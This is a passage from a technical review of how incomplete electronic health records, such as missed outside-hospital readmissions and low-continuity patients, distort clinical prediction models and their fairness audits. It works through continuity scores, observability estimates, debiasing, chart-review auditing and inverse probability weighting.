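| Everyone | Everyone | 0.806 | 7.3% | 18.6% | 17.2% |

A team that trained and tested a model only on well-recorded patients would report an AUROC of 0.90, but the same model would do little better than guessing for the three-quarters of diabetes patients with low continuity. Training on all patients lowers the AUROC by four points among the well-recorded patients and raises it by 22 points among the others, bringing it within a point of the model specialised for low-continuity patients.

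The racial gaps also grow when a model trained on high-continuity patients is used on low-continuity patients. The gap in wrongly flagged patients was 14.2 points in the high-continuity group. In the low-continuity group, the model wrongly flagged 69.5% of Hispanic people and 25.0% of White people, a gap of 44.5 points, compared with 8.9 points for a model trained on everyone. Testing the first model only on patients like those in its training data would therefore have missed most of the problem.

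However, these gaps depend on how the researchers define diabetes. When Huang and colleagues required a high blood sugar result as well as a diagnosis code, the model trained and tested on everyone wrongly flagged 5.9% of White patients, 4.9% of Hispanic patients and 1.1% of Black patients, although they write that false positives were consistently more common among Black and Hispanic patients. They also say their main concern is the false negative rate, because a missed case delays prevention, but their fairness table contains only false positives.

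The study's case-control design limits what its results mean for a clinic. The team matched each patient with diabetes to one without it who had the same age, sex and MPEC. Half of the people in the data therefore have diabetes, and the model can't use age, normally a strong predictor, to tell the two groups apart. The prediction date is also 60 days before the diagnosis for a patient with diabetes, but the day of an actual visit for a control. A model could learn to separate the groups by what staff record at a visit, and that clue might well not carry over between people with full and sparse records. This could explain part of the drop to 0.569, though nobody has tested it.

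The preprint is also unfinished, with "xx" in place of the study dates and several patient counts. It gives a median MPEC of 34.4% for the diabetes cohort, which is impossible if only a quarter of the patients reached the stated 20% cut-off for high continuity. The team attributes that cut-off to Lin and colleagues, who used "20%" to mean the top fifth of patients by predicted continuity, not a score of 20%. The general pattern appears under every definition of diabetes and in both insurance programmes, so it is probably real, but the size of the drop is much less certain.

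### How a score of 30% became "high" continuity

Lee and colleagues applied HEPS again in OneFlorida+, this time to adults on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. They used 5,462 patients from 2015–2019 to develop a model and 3,364 from 2020–2023 to test it. The average score was 20%, and 92% of patients scored below 50%. The team excluded anyone with a score of zero, so even these figures overstate the network's coverage.

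To choose a cut-off, the team looked up 30 chronic conditions and 12 common drugs for each patient, both in the EHR alone and in the EHR and claims together, and compared the results using the standardized difference. Among patients with a HEPS below 10%, the average difference was 0.29 for conditions and 0.32 for drugs. These differences fell as the score rose, dropping below 0.10, a conventional limit for acceptable balance, at a score of about 30%. The team therefore defined high continuity as 30% or more. In a similar test, Lin and colleagues had needed an MPEC of 60%.

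Records that lack 70% of a patient's encounters can still be good enough to identify a chronic disease, because doctors record it repeatedly. If the network had an independent 30% chance of capturing each visit, and six visits in a year mentioned high blood pressure, it would capture at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.7⁶ = 88%. It would miss 70% of heart attacks that lead to a single admission. Real visits aren't independent, since people tend to return to the same clinic, but the network would still be more likely to capture a lasting disease than a single event.

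The 0.10 limit is also lenient for rare conditions. Suppose 4% of patients have had a heart attack, about the rate in this cohort, but the EHR shows one for only 2.3% of patients. The standardized difference is 0.097, within the limit, although the records miss more than 40% of the heart attack patients. Researchers developed the limit to check whether two treatment groups are comparable. A cohort above the 30% threshold could still give a heart attack prediction model many false zeros, meaning patients who had a heart attack but are labeled as not having had one.

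### Predicting continuity, and the cost of making the prediction fair

Like Lin and colleagues, Lee and colleagues trained a model to recognise high-continuity patients without claims data. Their best version used boosted decision trees and reached an AUROC of 0.77. Its most useful inputs included the number of outpatient encounters, a triglyceride result and a recorded body mass index. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't reliably distinguish a patient who goes elsewhere from a healthy one who seldom needs a doctor, so it too might well fail to classify Marsh's neighbour as high-continuity.

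The model's accuracy was 71%, and its specificity, the share of low-continuity patients it correctly rejected, was 72%. If 24% of the patients tested had high continuity, as in the full cohort, then the model found about two-thirds of them, and only about 43% of the patients it selected had high continuity. A study that relied on the model would still consist mostly of patients with low continuity, although they would make up a smaller share than without it.

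A false negative here is a patient with good records whom the model would exclude. Lee and colleagues made this error rate their main fairness measure and found that it was 60% for Hispanic patients and 35% for White patients. They then applied adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to guess a patient's group from the first model's output and penalises the first model whenever the guess succeeds. They did this separately for each pair of groups:

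| False negative rate | Original model | After Black–White debiasing | After Hispanic–White debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 35% | 53% | 50% |
| Black | 25% | 50% | – |
| Hispanic | 60% | – | 46% |

The Hispanic–White correction nearly closed the gap, but mostly by making the model worse for White patients. The full cohort has 376 Hispanic and 884 White patients with high continuity. At the published error rates, the original model would miss about 226 of the Hispanic patients and 309 of the White ones, or 535 in all. The corrected model would miss 173 and 442, or 615 in all. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on the study, because the corrected cohort would be smaller but its ratio of Hispanic to White patients would be close to that of all high-continuity patients.

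The Black–White correction is harder to justify. The original model missed fewer Black patients than White ones, and debiasing doubled the error rate for Black patients and raised it by half for White patients. The rates became more equal only because the model now excluded about half of the suitable patients in both groups. Results also varied with the predictors used. With only those proposed by Lin and colleagues, Hispanic–White debiasing cut the false negative rate from 52% to 25% for Hispanic patients and from 35% to 33% for White patients. Both rates probably fell because the model selected more people overall, including more with low continuity.

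Without any correction, the share of Hispanic patients falls twice. They are 27% of the Black, White and Hispanic patients in the cohort and 19% of those with high continuity. They would be only about 12% of the high-continuity patients the original model finds. Even a perfectly fair predictor would leave the drop from 27% to 19% in place because, as Lee and colleagues note, debiasing does not address the reasons people's care is scattered.

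A second test of the method used 14,567 commercially insured patients in Louisiana. Their average HEPS was 31%, and the same 30% threshold emerged for chronic conditions. Without retraining, the model with all inputs had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.76, depending on the algorithm, and a version with fewer inputs reached 0.81. This is good evidence that the ranking carries over to another state and type of insurance. The paper's abstract also describes the model as fair in Louisiana, but the cohort was 78% White and had only 491 Hispanic patients. If 200 of them had high continuity, the 95% confidence interval for a false negative rate near 50% would span about 14 percentage points.

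### Why the two Florida studies disagree

Which groups have the thinnest records? The two Florida studies give different answers. These are the shares of each group with high continuity, calculated from the patient counts in both papers (for the 2023 study, using the broadest definition of diabetes):

| Group | 2023, all | 2023, Medicaid | 2023, Medicare | 2026, Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.5% | 33.3% | 11.2% | 25.3% |
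| Black | 34.5% | 42.0% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| Hispanic | 39.1% | 49.6% | 13.3% | 17.2% |

Hispanic patients have the highest continuity in the 2023 study and the lowest in the 2026 study. Lee and colleagues also write that high continuity was more common among White patients than Black patients, but their published percentages are each race's share of the high-continuity group. White patients make up 44% of that group mainly because there are more of them. The proportion of patients with high continuity is slightly higher among Black patients than White patients, by a margin barely larger than chance would produce.

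Insurance accounts for a little over half of the gap in high continuity between Hispanic and White patients in the 2023 study. High continuity was found in 40% of Medicaid patients, compared with 11% of Medicare patients, and Medicaid covered 71% of the Hispanic patients, compared with 38% of the White patients. If every group had the study's overall mix of Medicaid and Medicare, 30.7% of Hispanic patients and 21.8% of White patients would have high continuity, and the gap would shrink from 19.6 points to 8.9.

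It can't explain the reversal, because everyone in the 2026 study was on Medicaid, and Hispanic patients led among Medicaid patients in 2023. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the cohorts and the scores. The 2023 patients all had diabetes and at least a year of earlier records, so they were probably in more regular care than the general adult population of the 2026 study. Lee and colleagues also excluded anyone with a second insurer, which removed people with both Medicaid and Medicare.

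The scores also count inpatient and outpatient care differently. Under MPEC, a patient with one admission to a network hospital and none elsewhere scores at least 50%, however many outpatient visits are missing. If analysts count the missing inpatient share as zero for a person who was never admitted, that person needs 40% of outpatient visits on record to reach the 2023 cut-off of 20%. Under HEPS, 30% is enough to reach the 2026 cut-off. A group that uses the network's hospitals but not its clinics would therefore score relatively high in the 2023 study. Calculating both scores for the same patients could settle the question, but neither team has published that comparison.

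Even the effect of insurance differs by state. *Comparison of EHR Data‐Completeness in Patients with Different Types of Medical Insurance* (Anand, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that a Massachusetts network captured on average 30% of Medicare patients' encounters and 18% of Medicaid patients' encounters, the reverse of the order in Florida. One reason may be that OneFlorida+ has deliberately recruited clinics that serve poorer patients. An auditor therefore has to use local data to find out which group has the least complete records, rather than rely on findings from another network.

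### What claims leave out

All of these scores treat claims as a complete record of a patient's care, but insurers have no record of visits that a patient paid for in cash or made while uninsured. These gaps make continuity look better than it is. If Marsh had paid for four of her six Lakeview clinic visits herself, her claims would list four outpatient encounters instead of eight, and Northside's share of them would rise from 25% to 50%. Lee and colleagues warn that in hospitals with many uninsured patients, unrecorded care may be strongly related to ethnicity. A comparison of continuity between ethnic groups could then be wrong even if every link between the two files were correct.

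Insurers' files also vary in quality. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) linked University of Florida Health records to Medicare but left out private Medicare Advantage plans because their claims were not consistently complete. Its results therefore describe only people in traditional Medicare. The studies of misclassification also count a diagnosis as true if it appears in either source, so a wrong code in a claim looks like a disease that the hospital failed to record.

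The scores can also understate how much useful information a hospital holds, because they count every outpatient visit equally. Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data*, studied a hospital in Taiwan, where nearly everyone has the same national insurance and people average 15 visits a year, many of them to local clinics for minor complaints. A hospital that captured none of these clinic visits would have a low score but might still hold most of the information a study needs. The team therefore repeated its analysis using only claims from hospitals.

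It is more useful to check how well the records capture the events a given model predicts. Lee, Lu and colleagues did this for older patients with diabetes, an average of 12,895 people a year from 2013 to 2020. The hospital system's records contained 38% of all encounters in the Medicare claims and 68% of the deaths. The EHR showed high blood pressure for 78% of the patients who had it in the claims, but Alzheimer's disease and related dementias for only 34% of the patients who had them in the claims.

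The share of heart failure diagnoses captured in the hospital's own records rose from 29% in 2013 to 54% in 2020, although the share of encounters captured rose only from 36% to 42%. If heart failure had been equally common in both years, its rate in those records would still have risen by about 90%. A model trained on the early years and tested on the later ones would seem to underestimate the risk, even if patients' health had not changed.

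## Readmissions at other hospitals: the Duke studies of unseen outcomes

Outcome observability is the probability that an outcome that occurred appears in the database. It rose for heart failure in the Florida hospital system, which captured a growing share of diagnoses. Yan's (2025) doctoral dissertation at Duke University, *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, contains three studies of how unseen outcomes affect prediction models. Much of this work concerns readmission within 30 days of discharge. Duke's hospitals use a model to predict readmission so that staff can review medications and arrange follow-up for the patients at highest risk. Duke's records miss readmissions to hospitals outside its system.

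### A zero that can mean two things

Let Y be 1 if a patient truly had a readmission and 0 if not. Let O be 1 if the hospital's records would show that readmission and 0 if they would not. Then

recorded outcome = Y × O.

When Y is 0 the product is always 0, so the records never show a readmission that didn't happen. When Y is 1 they are right only if O is also 1. The observability of the outcome in group g is

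π_g = P(O = 1 | Y = 1, G = g),

and Yan calls it differential when it varies between groups. The assumption that errors run in only one direction is close to true for a hospital stay. It is less safe for a diagnosis, because doctors and billing staff do enter wrong codes.

An unseen readmission is recorded as a 0, the same value as no readmission, rather than left blank, so a check for missing data would not find it. In Rubin's scheme the true outcome is missing not at random, because only patients who were readmitted can have an unseen readmission. The usual remedies for missing data start from a list of the missing values, which the analyst does not have here.

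### What an audit reports when the hospital sees one group less

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are readmitted. In each group, a model flags 140 of these 200 and 80 of the other 800, so it works equally well in both. The hospital records 90% of the readmissions in A and 60% of those in B, regardless of whether the model flagged the patient.

| | Truth, each group | Recorded, group A | Recorded, group B |
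|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, flagged | 140 | 126 | 84 |
| Readmission, not flagged | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| No readmission, flagged | 80 | 94 | 136 |
| No readmission, not flagged | 720 | 726 | 744 |
| True positive rate (sensitivity) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 57% | 38% |
| Negative predictive value | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| Outcome rate | 20% | 18% | 12% |

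In group B, 56 of the 140 correct flags are counted as false alarms because the patients were readmitted to other hospitals. An auditor would conclude that the model's flags are much less reliable in B and might raise the threshold for that group. Patients in B would then get less follow-up than equally ill patients in A.

The true positive rate comes out right because the hospital loses 40% of B's flagged readmissions and 40% of its unflagged ones, and the ratio between them stays the same. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) proves the general result, along with its mirror image: if the records instead turned some non-events into events, the false positive rate would be the measure that survived. The positive predictive value has no such protection. It shrinks in direct proportion to observability:

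measured positive predictive value = π × true positive predictive value.

For B, that is 0.6 × 64%, or 38%. The negative predictive value rises instead, which makes the model look slightly better in the group with worse records.

The AUROC falls too. If h is the share of unseen readmissions among the patients recorded as having none, then

measured AUROC = (1 − h) × true AUROC + h × 0.5.

The last term is needed because recorded and unseen readmissions have the same distribution of predicted risks, so the model ranks one above the other no better than chance. In A, h is 20/820, or 2.4%, and in B it is 80/880, or 9.1%. If the true AUROC were 0.85 in both groups, the measured AUROC would be 0.84 in A and 0.82 in B.

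### When recording depends on the flag

The true positive rate is right only if flagged and unflagged readmissions are equally likely to reach the records. Here is group B again, still with 120 of its 200 readmissions on record, under two other patterns:

| Readmissions recorded in group B | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of flagged, 60% of unflagged | 70% | 15.5% | 38% |
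| 75% of flagged, 25% of unflagged | 87.5% | 13.1% | 48% |
| 50% of flagged, 83% of unflagged | 58% | 17.0% | 32% |
| Truth in every case | 70% | 10% | 64% |

The second pattern is likely when a model relies on earlier visits. Someone who usually goes to Lakeview has a thin record at Northside, so the model tends to predict a low risk there, and the person's next admission will probably also be at Lakeview. Northside's audit then leaves out both the missed case and the reason the model missed it. Adisa's readmission model for Beth Israel used admissions in the previous year as an input, so its nearly equal false negative rates across racial groups may be too low, and by different amounts in different groups. Using a model can have the same effect, because if Northside telephones the patients it has flagged, more of them may return to Northside when they fall ill.

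Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how wrong the measures could be for a similar problem in criminal justice, where courts have records of arrests but not of offences that led to no arrest. The extremes occur when the model flagged all the people with unseen outcomes or none of them. Suppose an auditor has the recorded counts for group B in the first table and somehow knows that exactly 80 readmissions are unseen, but not which patients had them. The true positive rate could then be anywhere from 42% to 82%, the false positive rate from 7% to 17%, and the positive predictive value from 38% to 75%.

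Unseen outcomes can hide a gap as well as create one. Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It has a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for White defendants. To test whether these gaps exist only because Black defendants have a higher recorded rate of reoffending, the researchers assumed that 12% of White defendants had committed unrecorded offences, enough to make the true rates equal. The gaps grew under most ways of distributing those offences between high-scoring and low-scoring people. The team thinks a model is unlikely to be better at flagging unseen offenders than recorded ones, and the same is probably true for readmissions.

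### A calibrated model that understates one group's risk

So far the model has been fixed and only the audit has been wrong, but most models also learn from the recorded outcomes. If the hospital in the first example trains a model that includes the group label, the model will predict an average risk of 18% in A and 12% in B. These match the recorded rates, so the model will pass a calibration check by group. The true rate is 20% in both groups, so the model understates the risk by 2 percentage points in A and 8 in B. If the hospital arranges follow-up at a predicted risk of 25%, patients in A qualify at a true risk of 28%, but patients in B qualify only at 42%.

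Now suppose the hospital leaves the group label out of the model and the groups are otherwise alike. The model will predict 15% for both, which is 5 points too low for everyone. The calibration check will show predictions 3 points too low in A and 3 points too high in B. The natural fix is to add the label or recalibrate each group separately. Either would make the calibration check look perfect but widen the gap in true error between the groups from 0 to 6 points.

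Yan, Pencina and colleagues (2022), in *Observability and its impact on differential bias for clinical prediction models*, studied this choice by simulation. They define a model's bias as the true risk minus the predicted risk, and differential bias as the difference in bias between groups. Each run had 1,000 patients, half of whom carried a group label, and one other risk factor. They generated true outcomes, then decided at random which outcomes the hospital would see. They trained one model with the label and one without it, and compared the predictions for new patients with those patients' true risks. They ran each setting 1,000 times.

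In one setting, both groups had an average true risk of 50%, but the hospital saw almost every outcome in one group and 27% in the other. Without the group label, the model underestimated risk by the same amount in both groups. Adding the label made the predictions almost perfect for the well-observed group and far too low for the other. In the recorded data, however, the label appeared to remove the disparity, reducing the measured calibration gap from about 37 points to almost zero. The measured AUROC differed by 0.152 between the groups whether or not the model had the label. By the formula above, unseen outcomes account for almost all of this difference, since a true AUROC of about 0.86 in both groups would be measured as 0.71 in the less observed one.

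In another setting, the label affected the true risk and the hospital saw 88% of outcomes in both groups. Including the label reduced the differential bias, and the measured calibration gap fell from 13 points to almost zero. Including the label therefore looked beneficial in the recorded data in both settings, although it helped in only this one.

A characteristic often affects both the outcome and the chance that the outcome is seen. Yan and colleagues found that it was generally better to leave such a characteristic out of the model if it raised the risk but lowered observability, and to include it if it raised or lowered both. A simplified calculation, in which the characteristic is the model's only possible input, shows why. The gap in the last two columns is the differential bias.

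| True rate, A and B | Share recorded, A and B | Recorded rate, A and B | Gap with label | Gap without label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20% | 90%, 60% | 18%, 12% | 6 points | 0 points |
| 20%, 30% | 90%, 90% | 18%, 27% | 1 point | 10 points |
| 20%, 30% | 60%, 90% | 12%, 27% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 20%, 30% | 90%, 50% | 18%, 15% | 13 points | 10 points |

Including the label helps whenever the recorded difference between the groups is in the same direction as the true difference and less than twice as large. In the last row, the higher-risk group appears to have the lower risk, and a model with the label learns that reversal. Leaving the label out is better there, but the remaining gap of 10 points is large.

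A hospital has only the recorded rates, shown in the middle column. Rates of 18% in group A and 12% in group B could come from a hospital that records 90% and 60% of outcomes in two equally ill groups, or equally well from one that records every outcome and has a healthier group B. The first hospital should leave out the group label and the second should use it, but no test on the recorded data can distinguish the two cases. This is the strongest result of the 2022 study, and it limits what a calibration audit by group can show.

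The team also tried a real example, using all discharges in 2018 and 2019 from one hospital in Duke's health system. A simple model predicted 30-day readmission from age, length of stay, source of admission and five other illnesses. They then added whether the patient lived in the hospital's county. The calibration gap between local and other patients fell from 1.8 points to 1.0, while the AUROC stayed near 0.64 for local patients and 0.69 for the others. Yan and colleagues consider the smaller gap misleading because they assume, without testing it, that living nearby affects only whether a readmission appears in the hospital's records. But people who travel to a referral centre may well be sicker than those who live near it, in which case the address belongs in the model. The example illustrates the dilemma but does not show which model was better.

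### Estimating the share that a hospital sees

Anyone who wants to know π needs information from outside the hospital. Continuity scores get it by linking each patient to an insurance file, which many hospitals can't do. Yan, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the observability of an outcome from an electronic health record*, propose a method that works with claims from other patients. It starts from the identity

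π = recorded readmission rate at the hospital / true readmission rate of the hospital's patients.

The numerator comes from the hospital's records. The denominator is the readmission rate in the claims data, with the claims patients weighted to resemble the hospital's own. To calculate the weights, the team pools the two datasets and fits a model for e(x), the probability that a patient with characteristics x comes from the claims. Each claims patient then gets the weight (1 − e(x)) / e(x), which is large for the kinds of patients who are more common at the hospital than in the claims.

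Suppose the claims contain 9,000 short stays, of which 20% lead to a readmission, and 1,000 long stays, of which 40% do. The hospital has 500 of each. The formula gives each long stay in the claims nine times the weight of a short one, so the weighted readmission rate is 30%. If the hospital has recorded readmissions after 24% of its stays, its observability is 24/30, or 80%. Using the unweighted claims rate of 22% would give 109%, which is impossible.

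The method assumes that the claims contain every readmission, that both sources measure patients' characteristics in the same way, and that every kind of patient at the hospital has some chance of appearing in the claims. Above all, it assumes that patients with the same measured characteristics have the same true risk in both sources. In simulations with 5,000 patients from each source, the estimates were accurate as long as the weighting model included the variable that both predicted readmission and differed between the sources. When the researchers left that variable out, the error grew as the two groups of patients became less alike.

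They applied the method to people on dialysis for kidney failure, nearly all of whom can get Medicare regardless of age. The hospital data covered 5,564 stays at Duke from 2015 to 2022, and the claims covered 53,009 stays in North Carolina from 2014 to 2018. The weighting model could use 270 characteristics, most of them groups of diagnosis codes. Weighting lowered the overall readmission rate in the claims from 30.5% to 27.4%.

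| Group | Recorded at Duke | Claims, weighted | Estimated observability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25.1% | 27.4% | 91.6% (86.6–98.0) |
| Men | 24.8% | 25.3% | 98.0% (91.3–107.9) |
| Women | 25.6% | 30.5% | 83.9% (77.4–90.5) |
| Non-Hispanic White | 23.6% | 29.5% | 79.9% (68.5–91.8) |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 25.8% | 26.8% | 92.6% (90.2–103.5) |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 26.3% | 57.2% (31.2–84.1) |

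An overall figure around 90% is plausible because Duke runs the only two hospitals in Durham County and dialysis patients have frequent contact with the people who treat them. The same hospital could easily record a much smaller share of some other outcome, or of readmissions among patients with looser ties to it.

The subgroup figures need more caution. The published observability of 92.6% for Black patients is probably an error, because 25.8% divided by 26.8% is 96.3%, which also fits better with the interval and the overall estimate. That would make the difference between Black and White patients nearer 16 points than the 12.7 reported. The estimate for Hispanic patients comes from only 93 stays, of which about 14 were followed by a recorded readmission, compared with an expected 24. That shortfall is larger than chance would usually produce, but the true observability could lie anywhere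 in a very wide range. The intervals also leave out part of the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the claims data were fixed.

The difference between men and women depends entirely on the weights. Duke's recorded rates for the two sexes are almost the same. Before weighting, the claims rates were 31.3% for men and 29.7% for women, so Duke would have appeared to capture a larger share of women's readmissions than men's. Weighting cut the men's rate by 6 points and raised the women's by about 1, which reversed the result. This correction may be right, but accepting it requires trusting the weighting model.

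The method may not be completely reliable. A code for essential hypertension appeared in 39.2% of Duke's stays but 0.8% of those in the claims. All of these patients had kidney failure in the same state, so the difference probably reflects how the two sources store or group their codes. These percentages cast doubt on Yan's argument that billing codes should be consistent because hospitals send the same codes to insurers. They also mean that about 420 stays in the claims may have to represent 39% of Duke's patients. The two sources also cover different periods, so if readmissions became less common during the COVID-19 pandemic, the method would count part of that decline as unseen readmissions.

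A more demanding test in the dissertation's appendix kept the 270 real characteristics and simulated only the outcomes. When the true observability was 100%, 80% and 60%, the average estimates were 112.5%, 89.8% and 67.6%. All three averages were about 12% too high, although the confidence intervals contained the true value about 93% of the time and Yan describes the performance as strong. If the Duke estimate has the same bias, the true figure is closer to 81% than to 92%.

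Even a rough estimate of observability is useful in an audit. If a model's flags were right half the time for both sexes, observability of 98% and 84% would give measured positive predictive values of 49% and 42%. An auditor who found a gap of about 7 points between men and women at Duke would therefore have good reason to suspect incomplete records before suspecting the model. Dividing each measured value by the group's observability would remove the gap, provided that the hospital records the same share of readmissions for flagged patients as for unflagged ones.

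### Learning from positive and unlabeled patients

Computer scientists study this kind of data in positive-unlabeled learning, where some cases are known to be positive and the rest are unlabeled. A patient with a recorded readmission is a known positive, while a patient without one is treated as unlabeled because they may have been readmitted to another hospital.

The simplest methods assume that labels are "selected completely at random", so every patient who has the outcome has the same chance c of being labeled. The probability of a recorded outcome is then c times the probability of a true one. An analyst who knows c can train an ordinary model on the recorded outcomes and divide its predictions by c. In group B, dividing 12% by 0.6 gives the correct 20%. Differential observability breaks the assumption because the chance of a label depends on the patient. A single c for both groups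 would be 0.75, giving predictions of 24% for A and 16% for B.

*PULSNAR Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random* (2022) reports that three algorithms built on this assumption estimated the share of true positives poorly when it did not hold. Its own method sorts the known positives into clusters, estimates the share of unlabeled patients who belong to each type, and adds the shares. That should help when unseen patients resemble some type of recorded patient, though it can't find a type that never reaches the records. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) offers a statistical test of whether selection was completely random. The test depends on a particular mathematical model of how labeled and unlabeled patients differ, so it does not overturn the Duke result about recorded data.

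Yan, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Partially Observed Long-Term Outcomes with Adversarial Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation*, apply the idea to outcomes that are unseen because too little time has passed. A hospital that wants to predict death within a year has to wait a year for complete data, and by then its patients and treatments may have changed. They combined an earlier group of patients, whose outcomes were complete, with a recent group whose outcomes were only partly known.

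Their method uses a neural network to condense each patient's record into a set of numbers, and trains it with three objectives. For the first, a second network is trained to distinguish recent patients from older ones using these numbers, while the original network is trained to make the two groups indistinguishable, much as adversarial debiasing does with racial groups. The second objective matches older patients who had no event with unlabeled recent patients, while allowing for some of the recent patients to be positives. The third requires the model to assign a high risk to recent patients whose outcome has already occurred.

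The main test used emergency department visits at Duke, with 20,000 from 2018 and 20,000 from 2021 for training and another 10,000 from 2021 for testing. The researchers knew which 2021 patients had died within a year but left the later deaths out when training the new method. About half of the year's deaths occurred in the first 90 days, and 17% in the first 7 days. A model trained on the 2018 visits alone had an AUROC of 0.869 on the 2021 test patients, and one trained on complete outcomes from 2021 had 0.907. The new method reached 0.909 using deaths from only the first 90 days after the 2021 visits. In a second test, the team predicted which children would have a diagnosis such as autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder by the age of five and a half. With only six months of outcomes from the recent group, the AUROC was 0.813, compared with 0.818 for complete data.

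These are good results for ranking patients. In both clinical tests, most of the improvement over simple matching came from the term that uses known positives. The same term pushed predictions upward and could worsen calibration, so Yan and colleagues say a hospital may need to recalibrate the model before using it. They report the clinical results for all patients together, so it is unclear whether the method works equally well in each racial group. The method also needs an older cohort with complete outcomes. Waiting longer will eventually reveal most deaths, but it will not give Northside a record of an admission to Lakeview.

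### Checking a random sample of charts

An auditor can instead determine the true outcome for a small number of patients, usually through chart review, in which trained staff read the full record. Reviewing one discharge summary can take up to ten minutes, so most samples are small and the results for minority groups are imprecise. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, present Infairness, a method that also uses data from patients whose records nobody has reviewed.

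Within each group, the method fits a regression that predicts the reviewed outcome from the model's risk score, its flag, and any other useful characteristics. It then gives every unreviewed patient i an estimated probability m_i of having the outcome and calculates the audit from these probabilities. For example,

true positive rate = (sum of m_i over flagged patients) / (sum of m_i over all patients).

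Suppose staff review 100 patients in group B. The model flagged 22 of them, and 14 of those had the outcome, as did 6 of the 78 it didn't flag. The reviewed patients alone give a true positive rate of 14/20, or 70%. If the hospital has another 10,000 patients in this group and the model flagged 2,500 of them, or 25%, the sample includes slightly too few flagged patients. Applying the outcome rates of 14/22 to the 2,500 flagged patients and 6/78 to the other 7,500 gives an estimated true positive rate of 73%.

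The estimates approach the truth as the number of reviewed charts grows, even if the regression is wrong. Because the regression includes the flag and the risk score, its errors cancel out on average among both flagged and unflagged patients. A bad regression mostly just fails to make the estimates more precise, as a good one would.

Gao and Gronsbell tested the method on a model that identifies depression from discharge summaries in MIMIC-III. They had labels from chart review for 416 patients and no labels for another 26,925. Only about 112 of the reviewed patients were non-White, and about 20 of those had depression, too few to estimate precisely from the reviewed charts alone how many cases the model misses in that group. The method helped most with the true positive rate, reducing the variance of the estimate by 64%. To get the same precision from chart review alone, staff would have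 had to read about 1,140 charts instead of 416. Estimates of other measures improved much less, and the smallest average reduction in variance was about 12%.

The paper also reports that Infairness detected racial gaps that the ordinary audit missed. Infairness estimated that the model was 9.0 points more accurate for non-White patients (95% interval 0.5 to 17.4), while the reviewed charts alone gave 8.5 points (−0.6 to 17.6). These results are practically the same, although only the first interval excludes zero. With several measures and four patient characteristics tested, an auditor should expect a few such findings by chance. The gain in precision is better evidence for the method than the newly significant gaps are.

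For readmissions, the difficulty is getting the true outcomes. A discharge summary can reveal depression that nobody coded, but Northside's charts may never mention an admission to Lakeview. Staff would have to telephone a random sample of patients or link one to insurance claims, and the recorded outcome could then be one of the inputs to the regression. The sample must be random because the guarantee for Infairness assumes that reviewed and unreviewed patients differ only by chance. People who answer the telephone, or whose insurer shares its data, may not be typical of patients whose readmissions the hospital missed.

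## Weights and bounds: correcting for patients who never entered or who left

Auditors can try to correct for missing patients with inverse probability weighting, which lets each patient on record stand in for similar absent patients. If the records include one in four patients of a certain kind, each recorded patient of that kind counts as four.

### How the weights work

Let S be 1 if researchers can see a patient's outcome and 0 if they can't. Let X be the patient's recorded characteristics, Y the outcome, and π(X) = P(S = 1 | X) the chance that the outcome is visible. Each visible patient gets the weight 1/π(X), and everyone else gets 0. Among patients with the same X, the weighted outcomes then average

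E[S × Y / π(X) | X] = π(X) × E[Y | X] / π(X) = E[Y | X],

which is the true rate for that kind of patient. Averaging over all kinds of patients gives the true rate for the whole population.

Suppose a hospital wants the one-year risk of heart failure in 200 patients, half of whom have recently moved house:

| | Settled | Recently moved |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Followed for the year | 80 | 40 |
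| Events among those followed | 8 | 8 |
| Weight | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 1/0.4 = 2.5 |
| Weighted events | 10 | 20 |

The 120 patients with follow-up had 16 events, a risk of 13.3%. The weighted risk is 30/200, or 15%. The unweighted figure is too low because the hospital lost a larger share of its higher-risk patients to follow-up. A query that codes everyone without a recorded event as 0, like the one at Northside, would give 16/200, or 8%.

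To use these weights, the hospital has to know which 80 patients it lost. Elena Marsh came back to Northside for a blood test after thirteen months, so she appears to have stayed all year. If she is among the recent movers, the calculation will count her false 0 two and a half times.

The derivation also assumes that the unseen outcomes are missing at random, so X must include every cause of dropout that also affects risk. Suppose that heart failure led some patients to switch hospitals, and that 24 of the 60 movers whom the hospital lost had it. The true risk among all 200 patients would be 42/200, or 21%, but the weighted estimate would still be 15% because the hospital's data would be the same.

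Finally, every kind of patient must have some chance of being seen, a condition that statisticians call positivity. If there were a third group of 100 patients, none of whom the hospital followed, their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. The estimate would stay at 15%, but it would describe only 200 of the 300 patients, and the true risk for all 300 could be anywhere from 10% to 43%. Following one person from the third group would barely help, because that person would count as 100, and the estimate would be 10% if they stayed well and 43% if they didn't. A regression can hide the problem, because it will often predict a small positive chance of follow-up even for a kind of patient who never appears in the data.

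### Patients who leave partway through

Follow-up often ends before the outcome window does. Let K(t) be the chance that a patient is still under observation at time t. In a twelve-month window, the outcome of a patient with an event in month 3 is known after three months of observation, while a patient with no event must be observed for all twelve. If K is 90% at three months and 72% at twelve, the first patient gets a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11 and the second gets 1/0.72 = 1.39. Patients who left before twelve months without an event get a weight of 0.

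Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, put such weights inside a fairness measure. They start from the concordance index, the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients has the event sooner. Their version asks this separately for each pairing of groups:

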